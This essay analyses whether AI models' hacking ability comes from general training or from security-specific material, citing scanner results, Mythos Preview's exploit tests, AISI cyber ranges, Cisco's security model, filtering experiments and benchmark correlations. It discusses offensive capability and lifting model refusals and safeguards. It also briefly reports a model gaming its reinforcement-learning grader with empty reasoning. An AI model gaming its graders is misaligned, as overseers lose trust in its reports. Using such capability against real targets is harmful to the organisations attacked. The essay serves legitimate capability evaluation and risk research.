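Many of the flaws in the web applications were missing permission checks, like the one that let the shop page show every customer's orders. A fuzzer would miss these flaws, but a small language model was trained on enough text about shops and accounts to detect that something is wrong. This advantage over tools like Mayhem has little to do with search speed.

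Longer investigations seem to need more capable models. On the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, the security engineer Niels Provos describes how he reproduced the OpenBSD finding with commercial models. He knew the flaw unusually well because he had added the faulty code himself in 1998. In his workflow, a coordinating agent keeps a journal and sends other agents to analyse the code, write tests or run them, but never reads the code itself.

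On the first attempt, the workflow identified the OpenBSD flaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but did not demonstrate it. Provos then used Opus 4.6 directly and steered it by hand until it crashed a real copy of OpenBSD. After he improved the workflow, it found previously unreported flaws in four widely used projects, though he helped somewhat in confirming them. One run with GLM 5.1, an open model, found an 18-year-old flaw. A run with Opus cost about $150 and one with Sonnet about $30. GLM cost about as much as Sonnet because it took more than twice as much text to reach a conclusion.

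GLM 5.1 is open but not small, and it ran on its developer's own machines. When Provos tried a smaller model, it could not run the workflow. This matters for the rest of an attack because moving through Fennel & Rowe's network also requires keeping track of a long investigation. None of these experiments tested whether a small model could do that, avoid detection, or persuade a bookkeeper.

However, the most capable model does not always find the most flaws. Curl, a program for transferring data, runs on billions of devices, and its developers had already checked it thoroughly. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes a report from Mythos Preview that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, while Stenberg counts three false positives and one ordinary bug. He saw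 no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months.

Later discoveries count against the explanation that those corrections left very little to find. AISLE (2026) reports finding six more vulnerabilities in curl by June. In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could not find any more. According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), AISLE then sent him 29 reports, and six of them became public vulnerabilities. On curl, at least, AISLE's scaffold seems to have helped more than access to Mythos. But AISLE's commercial system uses a range of models, so its success does not show that a small one would have been enough.

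### Is the generality in the model or in the system?

Fort built much of his own knowledge into his scanner. He chose the questions to ask about each file, the examples of common mistakes and the way to check a finding. If a small model finds a flaw with this help, perhaps the task did not need general intelligence, or perhaps the task did need it and Fort supplied it in advance.

By Chollet's definition of intelligence, Fort deserves much of the credit for the scanner's discoveries, just as whoever wrote a lookup table of attacks would deserve the credit for it.

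Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested whether scaffolds can replace ability in the model by giving weak and strong models the same help on a real codebase whose flaws were not yet public. They compared a minimal instruction with a detailed one that came with a map of how the program's functions connect and how data flows between them, and scored the models' findings by severity. The extra help raised the score by 86% for Gemma 4 31B, 36% for the mid-range GLM-5.1, and 20% for Composer-2.5, a strong but cheap model. For GPT-5.5, the most capable of the four, the score rose by 2%, which is within the variation between runs.

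The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.5 worked out without help what the weaker models needed in their instructions. If so, the people who design the scaffold can supply some of the general ability that a model lacks. But the experiment covers only four models, and even with the minimal instruction, a separate program had already picked out the suspicious files. Provos's failure with a smaller model also suggests that a scaffold cannot make up for everything a model lacks.

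How often somebody has to supply the generality matters more to an attacker than whether it has moved or disappeared. Fort wrote his scanner once and published it, so anyone can use his expertise on a thousand programs without being an expert. But somebody would have to repeat the work of reviewing the 30 to 40 best findings in FreeBSD for the next codebase, and a scaffold that needs an expert for every new target mostly helps experts work faster.

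A good test of the whole system would therefore be to change the target and leave the scaffold as it is. In HoF-Bench, one scaffold worked on three programming languages, though much less well on C, so it had some breadth within security. Somebody would have had to write a new part for it to phone bookkeepers, whereas a general system could learn to do that unaided.

Some of the work required no general intelligence from anyone. Fort's scanner reads every file instead of choosing where to look. That takes money rather than judgement, as does running a fuzzer on millions of inputs.

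However, the small model at the centre of the scanner, GPT-OSS-20b, is still a general language model with broad pretraining, though it has far fewer weights than the largest models. It has about 21 billion weights in total and uses a varying selection of 3.6 billion for each fragment of text, so the smaller figure is a better guide to the computation needed to run it than to the range of what it has learned.

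These experiments therefore show that a modest amount of general ability is enough to find many flaws. To show that none is needed, someone would have to train a model on program code alone and find that it did as well in the same scaffold. Even code contains a good deal of ordinary English. Stenberg notes that AI tools can spot when a comment in a program doesn't match the code, which requires understanding both.

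## General training and security training compared

GPT-OSS-20b is not a security model, yet it can recognise a serious flaw in an operating system, so it must have gained some security skill from its general training. How much skill a model gains this way matters to developers. If learning to program and reason well also teaches a model to hack, everyone who builds a capable general model is also building a hacking system. If the skill comes mainly from deliberate security training, developers can leave that training out, though someone else could add it to a small model later.

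### The claim about Mythos Preview

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit vulnerabilities. They describe these abilities as a "downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and add that the improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

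Their most striking evidence is how quickly the skill appeared. In March 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and got partial control of the program 29 more times.

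Details in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview make this result less dramatic. The test used the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without the sandbox that normally surrounds it, so an attacker would have needed more than these exploits to take over a real user's computer. Almost all the successful runs relied on the same two flaws, though Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models when those two were removed. Across both versions of the test, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

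Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst failure each model could cause, from a basic crash (1) to complete control of the program (5). Opus 4.6 caused one failure at level 3 and none above it. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully updated programs.

The gap is much smaller on easier tasks. On CyberGym, where a model only has to trigger a crash, Anthropic reports scores of 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI uses an updated figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which narrows the gap to 9 points.

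A modest general improvement could produce both a small gain on simple tasks and a large jump in exploit-writing. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, all of which have to work. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts ($0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$), while one that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds in about 67% ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). On a task with only one such step, the same improvement would raise the score from 80% to 98%. A sudden leap in exploit-writing therefore doesn't prove that the developer trained the model specifically for it.

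But a leap is not evidence against special training either, since practice at writing exploits would also make each step more reliable. It is better to check whether the model's other abilities improved at the same time, because the by-product claim would be hard to believe if only the security scores had jumped. Anthropic reports that other abilities did improve. Its index of general ability, which combines many tests, was rising faster by the time of Mythos Preview, though how much faster depended on the choice of data and method.

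The scaffold supplied little of the skill, which was already in the model. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program and a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. They had it rank the program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, started separate copies on the most promising files, and asked a final copy whether each report was real and important. Fort's scanner contains much more security advice. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run commands on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

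### AISI's tests of two versions

AISI first tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer one. According to Epoch AI, the newer version is stronger and is the one Anthropic gave to its partner organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI also says that some people who thought the model no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the earlier version.

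Both versions attempted two cyber ranges. The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control equipment.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |

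The earlier version was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's first report, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed Cooling Tower in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test did not measure its skill with industrial equipment.

Ten attempts by each version at The Last Ones are too few to measure the difference between the versions well. If the two were equally good, chance alone would give the later version six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes luck a less likely explanation.

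AISI concludes that a new version of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates. This complicates the by-product claim, because Anthropic has not published what it changed between the versions. The improvement might have come from more practice at ordinary programming or from security exercises.

GPT-5.5's result fits the claim that hacking skill is a by-product of general training, since a second company's general model reached a similar level within weeks. But the two companies compete for the same customers and could both have added security training.

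Since then, OpenAI's models have solved a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger protections and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' use for hacking.

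Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as general-purpose models. They started with network access but no passwords, and were told only to take control of the research department's Windows systems. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the protected services, and built or repaired their own tools. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

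AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges. It is more like scientific research than looking up an attack in a table, so it is some evidence that general problem-solving helps against unfamiliar targets.

However, the models had some advantages. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router let them reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. The test network had automatic protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders, and one of Windows' own protections was off for technical reasons. The network was also small and had no real users. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

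### Why outsiders cannot check the claim

The by-product claim is hard to check because "explicitly train" could mean several things. Suppose a developer gives a model 100,000 programming exercises during reinforcement learning, and 2,000 of them happen to involve repairing a vulnerability. The developer could truthfully say it did not set out to teach hacking, even though the model has had a lot of relevant practice.

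*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, restates the claim as "Anthropic didn't train Claude Mythos Preview on security-related tasks". This is a much stronger claim than Anthropic's, because a company can include tasks related to a skill in training without aiming to teach that skill.

Anthropic says it trained Mythos Preview on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The public internet contains a lot of security writing, so the training data must have included a good deal of it, and the model did not learn to hack from general reasoning alone.

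Carlini and colleagues point out that the zero-days the model found cannot have been in its training text, because nobody knew about them. The model therefore cannot have remembered those particular flaws. But programmers repeat each other's mistakes, so a model that has read about thousands of old buffer overflows may recognise a new one from the pattern.

To find out where the skill came from, an outsider would have to inspect the training data and the exercises, and probably retrain the model without some of them. Anthropic keeps the data mix private. It attributes the faster rise in its index of general ability to advances made by its human researchers, and considers the details too sensitive to publish, though it says it gave external reviewers some more information. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because a company would face more scrutiny if it had deliberately trained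 a model to be an expert hacker than if the model had become one unintentionally.

None of this is evidence against the claim. Its weaker version, that a developer can get an expert hacking system without aiming for one, is plausible because security work overlaps so much with programming. Mythos Preview was trained on security material, so it is not evidence for the stronger version, that a model would learn to hack equally well without any such material.

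### What security training adds

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, has published enough about one security-specialised model to show what the extra training did. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, describe Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a model with 8 billion weights. They built it in four stages:

1. They started from Llama-3.1-8B, a general model from Meta that had completed its pretraining.
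2. They continued the pretraining on 8 billion fragments of security text.
3. They fine-tuned the model on about two million examples of step-by-step reasoning, written with the help of a Google model.
4. They used reinforcement learning. The model answered each question five times, and a program marked each answer right or wrong.

In the last stage, the marking program at first checked only the final answer, so the model learned to give correct answers with empty or meaningless reasoning. The researchers had to add a penalty for such reasoning.

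Only a little over a quarter of the two million training examples were about security. About a third were mathematics and programming problems, and the rest covered conversation, following instructions, science and safety. The security model's developers evidently thought it needed a lot of general training.

They compared the result with Meta's own assistant version of the 8-billion-weight Llama model, with a Llama model nearly nine times as large, and with OpenAI's GPT-5, among others. Six of their ten security tests give a fair picture (scores are out of 100):

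| Test | Llama 8B | Foundation-Sec | Llama 70B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying known vulnerabilities by type | 53.1 | 75.3 | 68.4 | 72.8 |
| The same task with recent vulnerabilities | 47.3 | 70.4 | 60.7 | 70.1 |
| Identifying attackers' techniques in reports | 13.2 | 49.1 | 51.9 | 57.8 |
| Questions about security threats | 60.7 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 81.9 |
| Questions that combine several security facts | 33.5 | 41.1 | 50.7 | 64.3 |
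| General security knowledge (SecBench) | 74.9 | 72.5 | 84.2 | 88.8 |

Yang and colleagues describe their model as on par with the larger Llama model on a selection of the tests. Across all ten tests, their model did clearly better on the two classification tests, slightly better on rating the severity of vulnerabilities, almost the same on the questions about threats, and worse on the other six.

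Security training raised the classification scores by more than 20 points over the small Llama model's, but the two models were within 3 points of each other on the four tests of broad security knowledge. The fine-tuning data included questions about the same public lists of vulnerabilities and weakness types that the classification tests use. The test on recent vulnerabilities shows that the model did not just memorise the answers, but the task is still of the same kind, so in Chollet's terms this is local generalisation.

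Some of the improvement might have come from learning to reason step by step, which is unrelated to security. Cisco's earlier assistant model helps separate the effect of reasoning training from that of security training, because it started from the same security-trained model but answers directly. It scored 70.4 on the main classification test. Most of the rise from 53.1 to 75.3 therefore appeared without reasoning training, which suggests that the security material caused it. The earlier model scored 35.8 on identifying attackers' techniques, so reasoning training may have helped much more on that test.

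Foundation-Sec lost little general ability through its specialisation. It scored about the same as the small Llama model in school mathematics (82.3 against 82.2), slightly lower in programming (79.9 against 82.3), and lower in competition mathematics (43.3 against 47.9). It did better on graduate-level science questions (31.7 against 25.7), and graders preferred its answers much more often. The larger Llama model was far ahead of both in competition mathematics (73.9) and science (56.5).

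So a model with much less general ability than Llama 70B can be better at a particular security task. A modest amount of security training helped more than a ninefold increase in size for classifying vulnerabilities, though size helped more for questions that combine several facts.

But none of the ten tests requires a model to attack anything, so the scores cannot be compared with Mythos Preview's exploits or with results on AISI's ranges. They also do not show that a small specialised model can do what the best general models do. GPT-5 was well ahead even on most of the knowledge tests, and AISI's results show that OpenAI's models have since improved a great deal at hacking.

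Other security-specialised models began as general ones. Yang and colleagues list Lily-Cybersecurity-7B, whose makers trained a general model from Mistral on 22,000 handwritten questions and answers, and DeepHat-V1-7B, which started from a programming model made by Alibaba. DeepHat scored below the general 8-billion-weight Llama model on all ten tests, partly because it often failed to put its answers in the place the marking program checked. A system that knows a lot about security may not be much use to an attacker if it cannot follow a simple instruction about layout.

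Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors report capture-the-flag results that compare Alias Robotics' agent with people. Measuring how much the security training added would require comparing one of the company's "alias" models with the general model it started from, in the same scaffold. Without that comparison, most of the agent's performance could come from the scaffold or the original model.

Each of these models gained security skill from narrow training, but each started as a general model. Their results are therefore not evidence that the general model was unnecessary.

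### Models sold as "cyber" versions

AI companies also make "cyber" versions of their general models. Developers normally train a model to refuse many hacking requests, and they may add a separate program that blocks such requests. A company could make a cyber version by giving the model more security training, removing some of these refusals, or both, so a model called "cyber" may have had no extra security training. Removing refusals can raise a model's scores a lot without teaching it anything, because a model that refuses a task fails it.

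Anthropic and AISI have both lifted restrictions on models in this way. Anthropic did not block its partner organisations' requests when its monitoring programs flagged them, so that defenders could use all of Mythos Preview's abilities. AISI disabled safeguards before running the Astra models on Zero Energy. In both cases, users got more help with hacking because the model was allowed to do more, not because it had received more security training.

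GPT-5.5-cyber is harder to classify. Epoch AI lists it on CyberGym. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* uses the name GPT-5.5-Cyber for a model on AISI's chart of progress through The Last Ones, but AISI attributes that model's three completed runs to GPT-5.5. Neither Epoch AI nor AISI reports whether the cyber version had extra security training or only fewer refusals, so its results are not evidence for either route to security skill.

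A fair test would compare the cyber version with the ordinary model after switching off the ordinary model's refusals. If the two then scored the same, the cyber version's apparent advantage would come only from refusing less. Any remaining gap would be the effect of the extra training.

### Removing the skill

Comparing finished models cannot show whether hacking skill is a by-product of general training, because the models differ in too many ways. A model that is better at hacking than its predecessor has usually been trained with more computation, more programming practice and more security material. A developer can test whether the security material matters by training two models in the same way but leaving that material out of one.

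| Hacking skill without the security material | Ordinary programming skill | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | General training is enough to produce the skill. |
| Much lower | Almost unchanged | The skill depends on security material, and developers could leave it out. |
| Much lower | Much lower | Either the two skills are hard to separate, or the developer removed too much. |

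The result in the last row would need a further comparison, because removing any large body of programming text might make a model worse at both skills. The developer should therefore train a third model, leaving out an equal amount of programming text unrelated to security. If that model lost just as much skill, the losses would have little to do with whether the removed text was about security.

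Developers can remove knowledge by filtering unwanted text out of the data before training, or by unlearning, which changes a finished model's weights so that it no longer gives the unwanted answers. Filtering is the better test of the by-product claim, because a model that has unlearned something may still have much of the knowledge in a form that a little further training would bring back. Unlearning takes far less compute, though, because it doesn't require repeating the pretraining.

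The clearest results from filtering training data are in biology. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, researchers removed text on dangerous biology from 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and another 50 billion used near the end of training. The best filtered models did little better than random guessing on questions about hazardous biology, and their unrelated knowledge did not get noticeably worse.

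EleutherAI checked for side effects with four tests of general knowledge, language and common sense, none of which tested programming. A similar experiment on hacking would need a programming test, because filtering out security text would be most likely to damage programming skill.

Anthropic's alignment researchers did test programming in a filtering experiment of their own. Anthropic reports that filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in programming, prose or general knowledge. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the filtering removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect:

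$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

The other two thirds remained. The model also started with so little knowledge that the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen to a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

Neither experiment measured whether a model could break into anything, and hacking skill is probably harder to remove than dangerous knowledge of biology. Much of the danger in biology comes from particular facts, such as the properties of one organism, that a model cannot work out from the rest of biology. Hacking also involves particular facts, but a programmer who understands how a computer stores data could discover the buffer overflow without having read about it. If Carlini and colleagues are right that the skills for repairing and exploiting flaws improve together, a model that is good enough at repairing flaws will keep much of its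 hacking skill whatever its developers filter out.

It is also difficult to decide what to remove. Published attack programs are an easy choice. But a model can learn about both ordinary programming and security from a message in which one programmer tells another that a form accepts entries that are too long, and suggests a fix. A developer who removes all such messages to keep the model from learning about vulnerabilities also removes many of its best examples of careful programming.

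Finer filters might help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual fragments of text, aiming to reduce unwanted abilities without harming wanted ones. Such a filter could remove one paragraph about an attack and keep the rest of the programming manual. The paper also finds that filtering can still work when some labels are wrong, provided the pretraining uses enough computation. This matters for security, where even experts would disagree about many labels.

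Researchers have tried unlearning on cyberattack knowledge too, but they have mostly measured the effect with question-and-answer tests. A model might forget the standard name for a type of flaw and still find examples of it in the shop software. A convincing removal experiment would have to test the filtered model on exploits and cyber ranges as well as on ordinary programming. One participant in the forum thread *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* wants to explore how well filtering can remove offensive security knowledge without harming other software engineering skills.

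Even a successful filter might not keep a capable agent from hacking. An agent with internet access could read about attacks as needed, and a model that is good at learning might become competent quickly. The experiment should therefore test the filtered model twice, once without outside information and once with a library of security manuals. If it passed only the second test, the model would need the security material to hack, but would not need to have seen it during training. Anyone who wanted to prevent such a system from hacking would then have to control what it could read as well as its training data.

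Another participant in the thread doubts that developers would accept much loss of programming ability to make a model worse at hacking, because programming is one of the main commercial reasons for building these systems. If filtering made a model even slightly worse at ordinary software work, the company would lose some of the value of its most valuable product.

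## Whether security scores follow general ability across models

Comparing existing models is much cheaper than training a second copy of an expensive model without security text to see whether it hacks less well. If the models that do best at science, mathematics and ordinary programming are also the best hackers, then general ability and hacking skill at least occur together, which is the weakest of the four things "requires" can mean. The same pattern would be consistent with the stronger claims, but would support them much less.

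### Looking for a general factor

A study of this kind starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Researchers calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. If all the correlations are strongly positive, a single general factor, like the one Spearman found in school marks, may account for most of the pattern. In the simplest version, the score of model $m$ on test $t$ is

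$$x_{mt} = \lambda_t \, g_m + e_{mt}$$

Here $g_m$ is the model's level on the factor, and $\lambda_t$ is the test's loading, or how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The term $e_{mt}$ covers everything else, including luck and any skill specific to this test. Researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

If the formula is right, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72, and a test with a loading of 0.5 should correlate with those two at only 0.45 and 0.40. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the real correlations. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for, so the shares here are 81%, 64% and 25%.

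To include hacking, researchers would add columns for security tests. High loadings on the general factor would mean that security scores rise and fall with scores on the other tests. If the security tests correlated with each other much more than those loadings predicted, the analysis would need a second factor, which might represent a separate security ability.

### Factor studies of language models

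Kearns reviews three earlier studies that applied similar methods to language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) tested 29 models on 34 tasks and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.56. They settled on three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The largest, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. But 29 models is a small sample for this method, and the fit was worse than social scientists normally accept.

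Ilić and Gignac (2024) began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They first tried factors from a theory of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They got one by using a factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge, plus a general factor they named "Artificial General Ability". Every test had a high loading on the general factor, with an average of 0.81, and this factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. The average correlation between tests was 0.73.

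Ruan and colleagues (2024), who wanted to predict future models' scores, applied a related method to 77 models and 7 tests. Their largest component accounted for about 80% of the variance. The percentages from these studies are not directly comparable because the models, tests and methods all differed.

Kearns doubts that the general factor is an ability. Unlike people, language models have a design feature, their size, that predicts a lot of their scores. In a sample of 4,395 models, scores on 19 reasoning tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. An ordinary analysis with five factors produced a dominant one, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together and tended to rise with model size. Kearns then rescaled the scores to allow for their levelling off near 0% and 100%, and added size to the analysis. This replaced the dominant factor with two of similar weight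 (41% and 36%) and a smaller one (14%).

The evidence that the factor is only a proxy for size is weaker than this suggests. Size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on Kearns's dominant factor, and only 25% on Ilić and Gignac's. When Kearns subtracted from each score the value predicted by model size, the average correlation between scores fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out of the analysis, the dominant factor still split into nearly the same three parts, so the split seems to come mostly from the rescaling. But Kearns measured size by the number of weights, and a broader measure of scale that included the amount of training text might explain more.

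These studies give good evidence that scores on ordinary tests rise together. None of them included a test in which the model attacks a computer, so they don't give good evidence that hacking skill rises too.

### The cyber index

Epoch AI has combined about fifteen security tests into a single cyber index, using a version of the method it uses for its index of overall capability. The tests include capture-the-flag tasks at several levels of difficulty, simulated networks, exploits for a web browser's JavaScript engine, and simulated thefts from financial programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Only one test is explicitly about defence.

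A plain average of the scores would be misleading, because few models have taken every test and some tests are much harder than others. The usual solution is to estimate the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together. Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while model B has taken only the hard test and scores 60%. An index can rank B above A without a score for B on the easy test.

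The method also needs the highest achievable score on each test. In ExploitGym, for example, models try to take control of programs using 898 known flaws, but some of these flaws probably don't allow that. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, and reports that any ceiling of 50% or more would give similar results.

The index has risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025, so a model's height above the line can be converted into months ahead of the trend. If the line rose by 2 points a month, a model 14 points above it would be 7 months ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Mythos Preview was very probably ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

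Much of that lead came from two tests of exploit-writing, AISI's cyber ranges and the Ethereum test. The index is therefore better evidence of a jump in writing exploits and carrying out long attacks than of a jump in security skill as a whole. It provides little evidence about discovering flaws, because the best models had nearly maxed out every public test of this that Epoch AI found. Epoch AI instead looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations. That number was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, though spending on finding vulnerabilities had also jumped.

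To find out whether Mythos Preview's security skill had diverged from its general ability, we would also need to know how far it was from the trend on the overall index. If it were 7 months ahead on both, its hacking would be about as good as we would predict from its other abilities, but if it were on trend overall, something specific to security would have to explain the lead. But Epoch AI's analysis compares the two models only with the cyber trend. Anthropic's own index of general ability was rising faster by the time of Mythos Preview, so some of its security lead probably came from being ahead in most things.

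General models score very differently on the hardest tests. On CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attacks designed by Irregular, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark never succeeded. Those last two models may still differ in skill, because a model that fails at the last step of every attack gets the same score as one that fails at the first. A test on which many models score zero will therefore tend to understate how closely hacking skill follows general ability.

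### Comparing rates of improvement

Researchers can also compare how fast the two kinds of ability are improving. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that agents' time horizons have doubled about every seven months. That is an average over several years, and recent progress has been faster. METR's tasks are mostly software work, but Epoch AI notes that Lyptus Research has applied the idea to security.

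Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. If the horizon for software doubles every 7 months and the horizon for security every 4, then after 28 months the first will have grown 16-fold ($2^4$) and the second 128-fold ($2^7$). Such a gap would be hard to explain if hacking skill were only a by-product of learning to program. Equal doubling times would fit the by-product claim, but they would also fit companies increasing their effort on both skills at the same pace.

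### Attack scores and exam scores

Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, gave 18 models a set of general tests and two security tests, the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench and an early version of PACEbench. Three of the models ran twice, once with step-by-step reasoning on and once with it off, which makes 21 sets of results.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed *PACEbench* to be closer to a real attack than capture-the-flag tasks, which they say come with a "presumption of guilt" because the player knows that the target has a flaw. Some *PACEbench* tasks mix vulnerable machines with fully patched ones, so the model has to work out which are worth attacking. In others, the model has to use one captured machine to reach the next, or get past a firewall.

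The results are now history, since the best model solved only 10 of the 40 Cybench tasks and Mythos Preview has since come close to solving them all. But they are still useful for comparing skills. Anyone can calculate the correlations from the published scores:

| Other test | What it involves | Correlation with Cybench | Correlation with PACEbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 0.43 | 0.18 |
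| LiveCodeBench | Competition programming | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| SecEval | Questions about security | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| GAIA | Practical tasks that need several steps and tools | 0.89 | 0.89 |

GAIA, a test unrelated to security, is the best predictor of success on PACEbench. Its tasks include searching the web, processing files and combining the results. A model's knowledge of security predicts success less well, and its skill at mathematics barely predicts it.

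GAIA scores also seem to account for most of the correlation between science scores and PACEbench scores. Controlling for GAIA, as Kearns did for model size, reduces that correlation to only about 0.10. Controlling for science scores instead leaves a correlation of about 0.75 between GAIA and PACEbench.

These figures are rough because 11 of the 21 sets of results scored zero on PACEbench and several of the models come from the same family. Models with private weights had the highest PACEbench scores, but their developers may simply have done more training for agents. Among the 15 sets of results from open models, the correlation between GAIA and PACEbench is lower, at 0.62.

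Shanghai AI Lab concluded instead that success depends on specialised skills and strategic reasoning and does not follow directly from general ability, because several of the models with the highest general scores did not have the highest attack scores. For example, DeepSeek-R1 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude's step-by-step reasoning switched off, on nine of eleven general tests and on Cybench, but scored 13.3 on PACEbench compared with Claude's 41.7.

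One of the two general tests on which Claude did better was GAIA, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as general ability. Exam results are a poor guide to success on PACEbench, but the attack scores closely follow scores on GAIA, which measures planning and acting across many kinds of task better than any exam does. "Strategic reasoning" also sounds much more like general intelligence than a specialised skill.

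Switching step-by-step reasoning on and off gives better evidence about causes, because it changes how a model works without changing what it has learned. With reasoning on, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 7 Cybench tasks instead of 2, and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 2 instead of none. Qwen3-8B's SecEval score fell from 68.3 to 63.2, so better recall of security facts cannot easily explain its improvement. But each model tried each task only once per setting, so a few extra successes could be luck. Reasoning made almost no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which went from 8 Cybench tasks to 9 and scored the same on PACEbench.

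### More recent models

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested ten newer models on a larger version of PACEbench with 32 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.161 and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.012. These scores are not comparable with the 2025 scores because the tasks and their weights changed.

The paper repeats the 2025 conclusion, in nearly the same words, that a model can be dangerous without top general scores. The repetition adds no new evidence, because the table no longer lists general scores beside the security scores. The text and table are also inconsistent about whether any model got past the firewalls, but the ranking stays the same if those tasks count as failures for every model.

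The results do show that size alone is a poor guide to security scores. Seed-OSS, with 36 billion weights, solved 5 of the 17 single-flaw tasks, while Kimi K2, with about a trillion, solved 4. "Security skill" may also be too broad a category. Gemini 3 Pro came second at exploiting a single flaw on a known target but only sixth on tasks with several machines. GPT-5.2 came behind Gemini 3 Pro on single flaws but tied for first with several machines, so it would have been the better choice for an attacker who had to find the one weak machine at Fennel & Rowe.

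*Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) compares Reflection's open model Beam with other open models on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag tasks. The two best models solved 31 each, and the rest solved between 6 and 30. Reflection had removed exploit collections, malicious code and attack guidance from Beam's training data and trained Beam to refuse harmful security requests. If hacking skill depended mainly on that material, Beam should have done much worse than models of similar general ability.

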